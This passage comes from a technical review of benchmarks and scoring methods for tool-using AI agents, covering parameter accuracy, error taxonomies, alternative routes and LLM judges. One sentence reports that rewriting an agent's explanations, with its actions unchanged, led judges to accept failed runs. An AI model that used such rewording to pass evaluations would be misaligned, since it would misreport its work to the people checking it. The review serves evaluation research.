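| GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 42.9 | 20.8 | 60.2 | 23.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64.8 | 54.4 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 23.4 |
| Mistral Large | 59.0 | 38.4 | 11.1 | 68.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 48.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 68.7 | 13.3 |
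| Qwen1.5-14B | 42.3 | 18.9 | 6.3 | 60.1 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 9.1 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.6 | 36.8 | 4.3 | 69.1 | 8.3 |
| Yi-6B | 21.3 | 14.7 | 0.0 | 32.5 | 0.6 |

GPT-4o chose the right tool more often than GPT-4 but did worse on parameters and final answers. If ToolAcc and ArgAcc share a denominator and only calls to the right tool can count as correct in ArgAcc, GPT-4 got the parameters right in 62% of the calls where it chose the right tool, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

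GTA's scores are not strict stages, however. DeepSeek-67B completed only 9.1% of steps without an error but scored 23.3% on tool choice. When stages are scored in sequence over the same steps, a later score can't be higher than an earlier one. Either Wang and colleagues gave credit for tool choice on some steps that had errors, or the two scores cover different steps.

Wang and colleagues also used F1 to compare the tools each model chose in end-to-end mode with the reference set, across four categories of tool. GPT-4o beat GPT-4 in perception, operation and logic, but not in creativity. Claude 3 Opus had done better than GPT-3.5 on step-by-step tool choice, but in end-to-end mode it scored lower than GPT-3.5 in every category except operation. A model that picks the next tool well from a correct history may do worse when it has to build the history itself.

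### What ArgAcc compares, and how well it predicts answers

The paper's definition of ArgAcc mentions only parameter names, but its discussion of the results describes argument prediction as involving "both the value and the format correctness". The scores fit better if ArgAcc checks values as well as names. Models can copy parameter names from the schema, and in m&m's, GPT-4's score did not fall when it had to get the parameter names right as well as the tool. On GTA, GPT-4 scores 61.4% on tool choice but only 37.9% on parameters, which is a large drop if only names have to match.

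Wang and colleagues found that ArgAcc had the strongest correlation with answer accuracy. The published scores of all 16 models give these correlations with AnsAcc:

| Score | Correlation with AnsAcc |
|---|---|
| ArgAcc | 0.98 |
| ToolAcc | 0.90 |
| InstAcc | 0.87 |
| SummAcc | 0.66 |

They explain this as a "buckets effect", in which the lowest of the four step-by-step scores limits the final result, just as a bucket's shortest stave limits how much water it holds. For most models, the lowest score is parameter accuracy (ArgAcc). Llama-3-70B, for instance, beat Qwen1.5-14B on the other three scores but had a lower ArgAcc and gave fewer correct answers.

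The correlation is less informative than 0.98 suggests. Half the models scored below 0.5% on ArgAcc, although their answer accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 10.6%, so ArgAcc can't distinguish the weaker models from one another. The strongest models also tended to score well on every measure. Without GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the correlation falls to 0.92 for ArgAcc and 0.80 for ToolAcc, so ArgAcc still has the higher correlation. The comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is also suggestive, but their answer accuracy differs by only about nine of 172 tasks.

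Treating ArgAcc as a ceiling on answer accuracy is also a problem, because all 16 models had higher answer accuracy than parameter accuracy, even though a typical task needs about three calls. If every call had to match the reference, answer accuracy should have been lower. So some calls counted as wrong under ArgAcc must have been good enough, or the models must have recovered from them. Recovery is possible only in end-to-end mode, where a model sees the result of a bad call and can try again.

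### Errors that do not add up to 100%

Wang and colleagues also sorted failed calls into errors in the format of the call, errors in the format of its parameters, and other errors, mostly faults inside the tools. The table shows each type as a percentage of a model's errors, for eight of the 16 models.

| Model | Call format | Parameter format | Other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.3 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 100 |
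| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 19.1 | 13.4 | 111 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 60.3 | 20.2 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.3 | 82.9 | 4.3 | 91 |
| Mistral Large | 4.5 | 72.1 | 3.1 | 80 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.2 | 46.6 | 4.2 | 100 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 2.6 | 89.7 | 7.7 | 100 |
| Yi-6B | 98.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 100 |

The rows for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large do not sum to 100%, and the paper doesn't explain why. The discrepancy in each is too small to change which type of error was most common.

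According to Wang and colleagues, models tend to make mostly one type of format error. That is true of most of them, but Mistral-7B's errors split almost evenly between the two types. The percentages also don't show how many errors each model made. GPT-4 and Yi-6B both failed mainly on call format, but GPT-4 had the highest rate of successful calls of all the models, while the Yi models called tools often and frequently got the format wrong. The Qwen models made fewer calls and got more of them right than most other open models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend improving instruction-following in Yi and DeepSeek, and getting Qwen to call tools more often.

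### Later GTA scores and a change in "ToolAcc"

Later papers that use GTA report answer accuracy, ToolAcc and, because their models call tools by writing code, the share of that code that runs without an error. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents SPORT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own attempts at tasks. *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceR1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict several steps ahead. The table compares their results with the original ones, in percent.

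| Model | Source | Answer accuracy | "ToolAcc" | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | 41.5 | 70.4 | – |
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 57.1 | 63.4 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Li and colleagues | 57.7 | 56.1 | 100.0 |
| SPORT | Li and colleagues | 60.3 | 72.4 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Liang and colleagues | 49.2 | 56.8 | 74.2 |
| TraceR1 | Liang and colleagues | 56.7 | 65.7 | 87.4 |
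| GPT-5 | Liang and colleagues | 60.9 | 68.3 | 98.7 |

GPT-4o has a lower ToolAcc in the second row than in the first, despite giving many more correct answers, but ToolAcc does not mean the same thing in both rows. Wang and colleagues use it for the accuracy of tool choice and score the final summary separately as SummAcc. Li and colleagues describe ToolAcc as the correctness of tool usage and the quality of answer summaries, and Liang and colleagues describe it as accurate tool selection and summarization. A model could therefore lose points on the newer ToolAcc because of a poor summary, even if it chose the right tools.

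The answer scores are not fully comparable either. Li and colleagues' table has nine answer scores that don't come from the original GTA paper, and each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 156. GPT-4o's 57.05%, for example, is 89 out of 156. Li and colleagues therefore seem to have left out the 16 descriptive tasks. They also used different agent software, so the 15.5-point rise for GPT-4o can't be attributed to the model.

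With only 156 tasks, small gaps in scores mean little. GPT-4o-mini leads GPT-4o by one task, and SPORT leads GPT-4o by five. Scores at different levels can also be only loosely related. All of GPT-4o-mini's code ran, and it answered about as well as GPT-4o, but its ToolAcc was 7 points lower. *ReGRPO* evaluates its models on GTA with the same tools as SPORT, so comparing those two is safer than comparing either with the 2024 results.

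### Counting only the first error

When a run contains several errors, an evaluator can record only the first. This often makes sense because one error can cause the next. *ReGRPO* gives the example of a model that crops the wrong part of a document, gets no text back and then answers incorrectly. Counting these as three failures would overstate the problem, since a better crop might have prevented the last two.

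The drawback is that early errors hide later ones. Fang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ToolWeaver*, saw this in a text-only model that chooses among nearly 47,000 tools. They labeled the first error in each failed run by checking in this order:

1. If the run had more or fewer steps than the reference, they labeled it "redundant" or "incomplete".
2. If the length was valid but the tool didn't match, they labeled it "wrong tool".
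3. If the tool was right but the call failed because of a parsing error, a missing field or a runtime error, they labeled it "wrong parameters".

Choosing the wrong tool accounted for 71% of errors on tasks that need a single tool and 95% on the hardest tasks, which combine tools from different categories. Parameter errors made up 10–20% of errors on the simpler tasks but only 4.9% on the hardest ones.

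The model had not become better at filling in parameters. Fang and colleagues call the drop artificial, because few calls passed the tool-choice check, which left few that could fail the parameter check. The invented example below shows how strong this effect can be. In both sets of tasks, the model gets the parameters wrong on one in five calls to the right tool.

| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
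|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong tool | 50 | 80 |
| Right tool, wrong parameters | 10 | 4 |
| Parameter errors as a share of calls to the right tool | 20% | 20% |
| Parameter errors as a share of all first errors | 17% | 5% |

A developer who looked only at the last row might decide that parameters needed no more work. If tool choice then improved, many more calls would reach the parameter check, and parameter errors would seem to come back. Reporting how many calls reached each level would avoid this misreading.

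The percentages also don't show whether failures became more common. ToolWeaver completed 53.2% of the single-tool tasks and 52.2% of the hardest ones, so the main change was in the mix of errors.

The order of the checks also affects what each error label covers. ToolWeaver's "wrong parameters" label includes calls that software can't parse, which most staged schemes would catch first. No label covers invented tools, because constrained decoding prevents them.

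### Cascading penalties

An evaluator can keep scoring after the first error and let that error lower the scores that depend on it. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) uses such cascading penalties to check test scenarios that a language model wrote from tool descriptions. Its scores measure the quality of the generated tests, not of agents attempting them, but the same rules could apply to either.

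An LLM judge scores each turn on whether a tool was needed, whether the right tools were selected, whether they came in the right order and whether the parameters were correct. The overall score is the plain average, leaving out order when there is only one call. The parameter score is itself an average of six scores from 0 to 10, for completeness, names, values, types, format and relevance. The judge's instructions link these six:

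- A wrong parameter name or a missing required parameter reduces the scores for value, type and format to near zero.
- A wrong value does the same to the scores for type, format and relevance.

Suppose a ConvertCurrency call is perfect except that it converts the tip to euros instead of dollars, and the judge scores the parameter values 2 out of 10. Without the cascade, the other five scores would be 10 and the parameter score would be 52/60, or 0.87. The cascade lowers the scores for types, format and relevance to about 0, which reduces the parameter score to 22/60, or 0.37, and the overall score for the turn from 0.96 to 0.79.

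The lower score better reflects how useful the call is, since the user gets the wrong currency, but it is a poor guide to what went wrong. A table of average scores would show type and format errors even though "EUR" has the right type and format. A first-error label would instead record one wrong value.

The cascade also depends on the judge following its instructions. Among the 391 turns and scenarios in the evaluation, the judge gave less than full marks for values in 240 cases, but for types and format in only 46 each. Either most of the value errors were too mild to trigger the cascade, which starts at a score of 3 or lower, or the judge often ignored it.

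Averaging can hide a weak level even with these penalties. The judge gave full marks for parameters in only 42% of cases, compared with 98% for the decision to use a tool, yet the average overall score was 0.911. Karumuri and colleagues recalculated the results with two stricter rules, and the overall score fell to 0.851 with the harmonic mean of the four scores and to 0.781 with the lowest of the four. The ranking of the seven sets of tools stayed the same, except that the bottom two swapped places under the harmonic mean. Changing the rule can move a score by 0.13 without any change in the calls, so scores from papers with different rules are not comparable, even if the rankings are.

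### Strict and partial credit

A task with several calls raises the further choice of whether one mistake should cost the whole task. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolCall*, report results both ways on 6,163 text-only conversations from seven benchmarks. In the main test, each model had 20 tools to choose from. There are four scores:

| Score | What earns credit | Credit for a partly correct run |
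|---|---|---|
| Strict precision | The right number of calls, all with the right tool names | None |
| Flexible precision | Each call with the right tool name | Yes |
| Strict parameter accuracy | Each call with the right tool and exactly the right parameters | Yes |
| Flexible parameter accuracy | Each call with the right tool and the right or similar parameters | Yes |

"Strict" means different things for precision and parameter accuracy. Strict precision gives a run full marks if all its tool names match and none otherwise, so a run with every parameter wrong can still get full marks. Strict parameter accuracy requires an exact match, but a run with some wrong calls still gets partial credit. Parameters count as "similar" if they score at least 0.7 on ROUGE-L, which measures text overlap.

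Flexible precision also differs from ordinary precision because it counts each missing call as an empty, wrong call. If the Swiss bill needs ReadText, WebSearch and Calculator and the model makes only the first two calls, ordinary precision is 1.00, flexible precision is 0.67 and strict precision is 0.

The next table shows precision, in percent, for single requests that need several calls and for conversations with several turns. The UniToolCall model is Qwen3-8B after training on the paper's data. The models ran either without extended reasoning or in faster versions.

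| Model | Several calls: strict | Several calls: flexible | Several turns: strict | Several turns: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 83.3 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 34.8 |
| UniToolCall | 80.7 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.0 | 79.9 | 8.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.7 | 65.3 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 39.0 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 25.8 |

Strict precision can't distinguish most of these models on conversations with several turns. Only Qwen3-32B scored above zero, because a single wrong tool anywhere in a conversation reduces that conversation's score to zero. Flexible precision separates the same models by more than 20 points, but it doesn't show whether a model made a few mistakes in every conversation or handled some well and failed completely on others.

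Liang and colleagues also report the share of conversations still free of errors after each turn, a measure that falls between the two. With the original Qwen3-8B, 3.3% of BFCL conversations were still error-free after the second turn, compared with 50.0% after training. Both models score zero on strict precision over whole conversations.

Strict credit suits tasks where one wrong call does lasting damage, such as a payment to the wrong account. Partial credit is more useful for tracking progress during development, when most runs still contain an error.

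### Did training improve the parameters?

The UniToolCall results also provide a test of the assumption behind the 72% in the example above. Liang and colleagues ran the original Qwen3-8B a second time with only the required tools on the list, which nearly eliminates errors in tool choice while keeping the model and tasks the same. The table covers requests that need one call, so dividing the exact-parameter score by the right-tool score gives parameter accuracy among calls to the right tool.

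| Model and tool list | Right tool | Right tool and exact parameters | Exact parameters among right-tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 20 tools | 66.9% | 19.8% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, required tool only | 96.1% | 28.7% | 30% |
| UniToolCall, 20 tools | 92.9% | 27.1% | 29% |

Based on the first row, raising tool choice to 96.1% should bring the exact-parameter score to 28.4%, and the actual score was 28.7%. The calculation worked because, in this test, the calls that had failed at tool choice were no harder to fill in than the others. The repaired calls in the constrained-decoding test did much worse, so the assumption of equal difficulty needs to be checked for each level and benchmark.

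For requests that need one call, the parameter score rose from 19.8% to 27.1% after training because the model chose the right tool more often. Parameter accuracy over calls to the right tool stayed at about 30%, so the table doesn't support Liang and colleagues' view that the higher score reflects improved parameter generation. For requests that need several calls, parameter accuracy over calls to the right tool works out to roughly 71% before training and 74% after it, so the parameters themselves may have improved slightly.

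## Tasks with more than one correct route

Any score that compares a model's calls with a reference counts calls that differ from it as mistakes, even when they solve the task. Suppose the reference contains ReadText and then Calculator, but a model that can see images reads the prices on the restaurant bill unaided, calls only Calculator and correctly answers 6.00. The evaluator counts ReadText as a missed call.

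The table compares this run with three others. In the first, the model enlarges the photograph with CropImage and reads the prices itself. In the second, it has a RunCode tool and writes a single script that reads the bill and does the arithmetic. In the third, it calls the same tools as the reference but wrongly includes the drink when it calculates the tip.

| Calls the model made | Precision | Recall | F1 on tool names | Answer |
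|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| CropImage, Calculator | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 |
| RunCode | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| ReadText, Calculator (with the drink) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.35 |

The only run with a wrong answer gets full marks. Comparing parameter values would catch the error in the drink, but it wouldn't raise the scores of the other three runs, which answered correctly. According to *DynSTEER* (2026), most methods for evaluating trajectories rely on a single reference path and so penalize legitimate strategies that depart from it. This probably penalizes strong models most, since they can do more without tools.

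### Accepting several references

The simplest remedy is to list the other correct routes and score each run against the closest one, as ToolScan does. This works well when there are only a few routes. But four independent lookups can come in 24 orders, and if either of two tools can do each lookup, there are 384 routes. Recording which calls depend on which avoids listing every order but doesn't help with substitute tools.

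Writing references is also slow. *EgoBench*'s annotators completed 2.2 tasks per hour on average, so one reference for each of its 1,590 tasks would take about 720 hours. Two annotators working independently agreed 96.92% of the time, which is good evidence that the references are correct but doesn't show that other routes are wrong.

Accepting alternative plans raised GPT-4's score in m&m's by only 1.8 points, so a single reference plan may usually be enough for planners that, like those in this test, can't see the images. Models that can see the images may have another route, which is to read the picture without a tool.

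A language model can write the extra references with less effort. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) did this for GTA, which has one reference chain per task, by asking GPT-4o for every order of the calls that would still lead to the right answer. Their prompt allowed only the tools already in the chain, so it could not have produced any of the three alternatives in the table for the restaurant bill.

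### Checking the final state

An evaluator can also ignore the model's route and check what the model changed. In one *EgoBench* task, a shopper holding two bottles of wine asks for their total price. The shopper then asks the model to add the cheapest wine under 150 yuan from the same country as the gold-capped bottle to the cart, and finally asks for the taxes on the cart. The model has to identify the bottles in a video, look them up in a database and update the cart.

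*EgoBench* scores such tasks in three ways. ToolSucc is the share of tasks on which the model makes every reference call, whatever else it does. ResultSucc is the share on which the final database matches the one that the reference calls produce. JointSucc, the main score, requires both.

Extra calls can inflate ToolSucc. The database comparison in JointSucc detects extra calls that change the database, such as adding a second wine, but not extra lookups. All eight models made many calls outside the reference. The highest precision was 8.9%, or about 11 calls for every match. Low precision doesn't necessarily indicate brute force, because the reference lists only the key calls and a valid search by another route also lowers precision.

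The next table shows two models' scores in percent when the shopper makes the whole request at once and when the shopper reveals it step by step. The last two columns follow from the other three by subtraction.

| Model and request | ToolSucc | ResultSucc | JointSucc | Right database, reference calls missing | All reference calls, wrong database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, all at once | 43.8 | 52.7 | 41.6 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
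| Gemini-3.1-Pro, step by step | 47.1 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, all at once | 28.3 | 38.4 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 2.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, step by step | 31.0 | 32.6 | 24.7 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

When Gemini received the whole request at once, it left the database in the correct state on 11% of tasks without making all the reference calls. Those runs make up almost a fifth of its failures under JointSucc. Some may be valid alternatives, such as reading a price from the label in the video instead of looking it up. Others may be lucky guesses about which wine qualified. Others may have skipped steps that don't change the database, such as working out the total price and taxes. All of these runs pass ResultSucc and fail JointSucc, so someone would have to read them to tell which were valid.

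The rejected runs also distort *EgoBench*'s error statistics. If a model never looked up a product that the reference identifies, the classifier records a perception error, even if the model read the label correctly. If another reference call is missing, it records a logic error. *EgoBench* attributes most failures to misperception and faulty logic, but some of those runs may therefore have contained no error.

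A state check doesn't help when a task doesn't change the state. For example, calculating a tip leaves the database unchanged whether the model answers 6.00 or 7.35.

*EnvFactory* (2026), which trains models to use tools, combines the two kinds of evidence less strictly:

reward = α × match with the reference calls + (1 − α) × match with the final state − γ × length penalty

Here α and γ are weights that the developer chooses. *EnvFactory* does not rely on the reference alone because independent lookups can come in any order, and a parameter such as the maximum number of results can have several acceptable values. Suppose α is 0.5 and a valid alternative reaches the right state but scores only 0.5 for its match with the reference. It loses some reward under this formula, getting 0.75 before the length penalty, but JointSucc would give it zero.

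### TRACE: judging the steps without a reference

An LLM judge can assess a route that nobody anticipated. Kim and colleagues built a framework for this called TRACE, which has no connection with the TRACER study of tool shortlists. It stores every call in an "evidence bank", which records the tool, its input and its output. A judge then uses the bank to produce three scores:

- **Efficiency** applies only to runs with a correct answer. The judge picks the smallest set of stored results that supports the answer, and the score is the size of that set divided by the total number of results.
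- **Hallucination** measures whether the model's written reasoning at each step follows from the results stored so far.
- **Adaptivity** measures whether the model tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

To test the judges, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert flaws, such as repeated calls and misread results, into correct GTA trajectories. The table shows five judges' accuracy, in percent, at classifying steps as efficient or wasteful, first from the plain transcript and then with the evidence bank.

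| Judge | Plain transcript | Evidence bank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.5 | 94.2 |
| o3-mini | 90.2 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.7 | 70.5 |

The evidence bank helped every judge. But these figures measure how well the judges found planted flaws, not how often they agreed with people about real runs. Three language models also checked the test data. A person who reviewed a sample of their verdicts agreed with 98.79% of them, which supports the labels but provides little evidence about the judges.

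Kim and colleagues also tested TRACE on trajectories that were all correct and efficient, so an ideal judge would give 100%. The four larger judges gave average efficiency scores of 94–99%. However, these trajectories were the reordered GTA chains, so the test doesn't show how TRACE handles a different tool or a skipped call.

The restaurant bill suggests that Kim and colleagues' evaluation would have trouble with a skipped call. The run with only Calculator would probably score full marks for efficiency, because its one call was necessary. But no tool returned the prices, and the evaluation treats the use of knowledge from outside the evidence bank as hallucination. That rule makes sense for a planner that can't see the photograph, since any prices it used would be invented, but the rule counts a correct reading as an error when the model can see the photograph.

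Different judges can also score the same real runs differently. When Llama-3.1-8B attempted the GTA tasks, Llama-3.3-70B gave it 95% for avoiding hallucination and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 68%. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the framework and the runs are the same.

The adaptivity score gives a model credit for switching to a working tool when another is unavailable, an alternative route that a fixed reference would penalize. To test this, Kim and colleagues added tools, such as FastOCR, that always reported being unavailable. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini had almost the same answer accuracy (52.8% and 52.6%), but their average adaptivity was 81% and 63%. The o3-mini average may rest on very few cases, since all of that model's published adaptivity scores are consistent with just 22 tool failures.

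### Agent-X: comparing judges with people

*Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human graders. Its benchmark has 14 tools and 828 tasks based on images and videos, with about three steps in each task. GPT-4o drafted the reference solutions and people corrected them. GPT-4o then graded each model's steps against these references, and Qwen-14B and human graders also graded the steps.

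The three agreed closely on the final answer (correlation 0.98) and on whether the model used its tools correctly (0.96). They agreed much less on grounding, meaning whether the steps referred to the right objects in the image (0.34), and on whether the reasoning was consistent (0.32). Cohen's kappa for consistency was only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

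Ashraf and colleagues say that the ranking of models stayed the same whoever did the grading. Their grounding scores contradict this.

| Model | GPT-4o as judge | Qwen-14B as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

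When GPT-4o was the judge, it ranked itself first and Gemini-2.5-Pro last, while human graders ranked Gemini first and GPT-4o last. The human graders saw only a small sample of tasks, which could explain part of the difference, but Qwen-14B also ranked Gemini first when it was the judge. GPT-4o may have favored answers that resembled its own, or that resembled the reference solutions it had drafted. Either explanation would fit the concern about model judges that led Zhou and colleagues not to use them for matching calls in M³-Bench.

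Human graders also gave credit for valid calls that automatic scripts had rejected as badly formatted. This flexibility helps when measuring whether the model chose a sensible action, but a call that software can't read would still fail in use.

### What judges miss in parameters

Judges have particular trouble with parameter values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found that judges tend to accept a value that appears in the text they receive and reject one that doesn't. In one example, all four judges rejected a correct vehicle identifier because it came from an earlier tool result that they couldn't see. Larger judges, with up to 27 billion weights, still had the problem. When the researchers hid the source of the right value and left a wrong one visible, no judge did better than chance at telling correct values from incorrect ones. Showing judges the full history helped with values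 from earlier steps.

A photograph creates the same difficulty. Suppose ReadText misreads the price of the second dish as 27.50, but the model reads the correct price, 21.50, from the image and uses that. A judge given only the text of the run has ReadText's wrong price and no source for the right one, so it may well reject the correct calculation. Judges of multimodal runs therefore need the original images as well as the transcript.

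Evaluators can test for this weakness before relying on a judge. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a reference trajectory, for example by changing a parameter value or removing a required parameter, and checks whether the judge prefers the original to the damaged version.

Judges can also mark failed runs as successful. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting a web agent's explanations, without changing its actions or observations, made judges accept many more failed runs.

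One compromise is to show the judge a reference solution but allow others. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the prompt tells GPT-4o, the judge, that the reference is not the only valid solution. GPT-4o then reports whether the choice of tools, their order and the use of their results were reasonable. It doesn't report separately on parameter values, so an evaluator using this prompt would need another check for them.

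Close agreement with exact matching is not clear evidence that a judge handles alternative routes well. On *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), Claude-4 had a judge score of 8.549 and an exact-match score of 0.846 on simple tasks, and scores of 4.882 and 0.445 on hard ones. *TRAJECT-Bench* concludes that the judge is a good stand-in for exact match. But a judge that accepted many valid alternatives should give noticeably higher scores than exact match on a common scale, so either there were few alternatives or the judge rejected most of them.

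A fixed reference gives the same result each time and lets anyone see why a call failed. It makes sense to keep it for values with one right answer, such as an account number, and to use a judge only for runs that reach the right result by another route. People could then check a sample of the judge's decisions. On *EgoBench*, this would mean reviewing about one in nine of the runs in which Gemini received the whole request at once, instead of all of them.

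### After the first mistake

A model also leaves the reference route when it makes an error, and the best next call may then not be in the reference. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) studied how errors spread through a chain of calls and found that a fixed reference does not show much of what happens after an error.

Their text-only tasks need between one and eight calls. Each tool turns one whole number into another, using constants that the model never sees. The next tool depends on whether the current number is even or odd, so a wrong choice changes the number and may change which tool is right for the next step. Five open-weight models attempted the tasks both with a correct history before each step (teacher forcing) and with their own history. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's calls that had the right tool and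 parameters.

| Calls in the task | Correct history | Own history | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2 | 59.2 | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0 | 36.5 | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2 | 17.9 | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3 | 17.4 | 68.0% |

With a correct history, accuracy declined only gradually as tasks got longer. When the model worked from its own history, most of the drop therefore came from its earlier mistakes. Another small model, Allam-2-7B, lost 68.4% of its accuracy on six-call tasks. Llama-3.3-70B lost 19%, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so not all models lose this much.

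Short tasks can hide the effect of an error on later steps. Six of Llama-3.3-70B's seven errors on four-call tasks came at the last step, so they could not affect any others.

None of the 869 calls a model made after going wrong matched the reference. The scoring made this result almost inevitable, so it doesn't show that the model couldn't recover. Suppose the current number is 10 and the model should call tool A, which would return 34. It calls tool B instead and gets 57. Because 57 is odd, the rule now requires tool B, and the model correctly calls it with 57. But the reference call is to tool A with 34, a number the model was never given and can't work out, so its correct decision scores zero, just as a random one would.

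Noorain and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how badly an error damaged later calls. The estimates were 0.92 for one language model and 0.73 for the other, even though the scoring rule had fixed the true value at 1. None of the technical checks showed a problem. Other studies that estimate recovery from exact matches could make the same mistake.

The remedy is to give credit for a call that continues correctly from the value the model actually has. Applying this rule to saved outputs required no new model calls. The estimated drop in accuracy after an error fell from 100% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32% for Allam-2-7B. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 2–27% and 7–50%. The parameters were also easy to fill in, since the model only had to copy a number from the previous turn.

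This scoring takes more work, and results are harder to compare across systems because the correct next call can differ between runs. A high score also no longer means the task succeeded. Suppose a model calculates the Swiss tip as 6.90 instead of 6.00 and then converts 6.90 francs to dollars. With a fixed reference, both calls count as wrong. Under the new rule, only the calculation counts as an error, which gives a developer a better idea of what to fix, but the user still gets the wrong amount.

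Exact matching may be a less misleading measure of recovery from errors on tasks with photographs. A model that has misread a price on a bill can look at the bill again, find the right price and return to the reference route. This was practically impossible with Noorain and colleagues' hidden numbers.

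## Whether a correct call leads to a correct answer

A call can match the reference in every respect and still not lead to a correct answer. On the restaurant bill, ReadText may misread a price, or the model may give the user a figure other than the 6.00 that Calculator returns. The model may also give a correct answer that it could have reached without the call. Scores for individual calls miss these cases because they cover only the steps before the tool runs. On GTA, models with higher parameter accuracy gave more correct answers, but that correlation is across models, so it can't show whether a particular call led to a particular answer.

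### Where failed runs go wrong

In *OpenVLHarness*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives a multimodal model nine tools, including an object detector, a text reader, a depth estimator and web search. An LLM judge, Kimi K3, then examined 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B on 22 benchmarks. They gave the judge the images, the correct answer and the full record of calls, and it assigned each run one of six main causes. The examples in the table apply these causes to the bill.

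| Cause | Example on the bill |
|---|---|
| Tool not called | The model guesses a blurred price instead of enlarging it |
| Tool output wrong | ReadText returns 27.50 for 21.50 |
| Tool output unusable | ReadText returns a long list of characters and coordinates |
| Tool output ignored | Calculator returns 6.00 and the model answers 7 |
| Reasoning error | The model reads every price correctly but includes the drink |
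| Label or question issue | The benchmark's own answer is wrong |

The mix of causes varied greatly between benchmarks. This table gives the share of failures, in percent, on five of them.

| Benchmark | Not called | Output wrong | Output unusable or ignored | Reasoning error | Label issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSCD-LVIS (finding every object) | 0 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MMSearch-Plus (searching the web) | 62 | 13 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
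| EmbSpatial (positions in a room) | 75 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| MindCube (combining several views) | 25 | 3 | 2 | 70 | 0 |
| SimpleVQA (facts about images) | 14 | 18 | 11 | 42 | 14 |

Across the five benchmarks on counting and locating objects, wrong tool output caused 75% of the failures, even though fewer than 1% of the model's calls returned an error. The most common problem was that a tool ran normally but missed some of the objects, especially in crowded images.

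The "tool output wrong" category includes errors that may not be the tool's fault, such as bad crops, which usually result from the model's own coordinates. The judge also infers some of these errors from the correct answer. If the detector finds three objects and the answer is five, the judge marks the output as wrong, although the model may have asked for the wrong object. People agreed with the judge's labels on 92 of 100 sampled failures. Because the judge examined only failed runs, the results don't show how often a model got a wrong result from a tool and still answered correctly.

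Models rarely ignored a correct result or failed to understand it. These two causes together accounted for 3–8% of failures in each group of benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how their system presents results, for example as a labeled picture instead of raw numbers. In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by 3.4 points when it was given readable summaries instead of raw output, along with fuller tool descriptions. With raw output, the model scored lower on general image questions than it had without tools (52.4% against 58.0%).

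### Problems solved with tools and without them

A correct answer after a call is weak evidence that the call helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes code, runs it and answers, but the code only reloads and redisplays the photograph. A model with no tools answers correctly at the first attempt.

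They studied two small open agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit images, extract text or do calculations. The tests used 15 benchmarks of photographs, text reading, charts and visual mathematics, and compared five settings:

| Setting | What the model has |
|---|---|
| Tools on | The agent as released |
| Tools off | The same agent, with a prompt that forbids code |
| Text reasoner | A separate model that sees the image but never learned to call tools |
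| Call only | The agent's own call, with the result left blank |
| Result only | The result, with the call removed |

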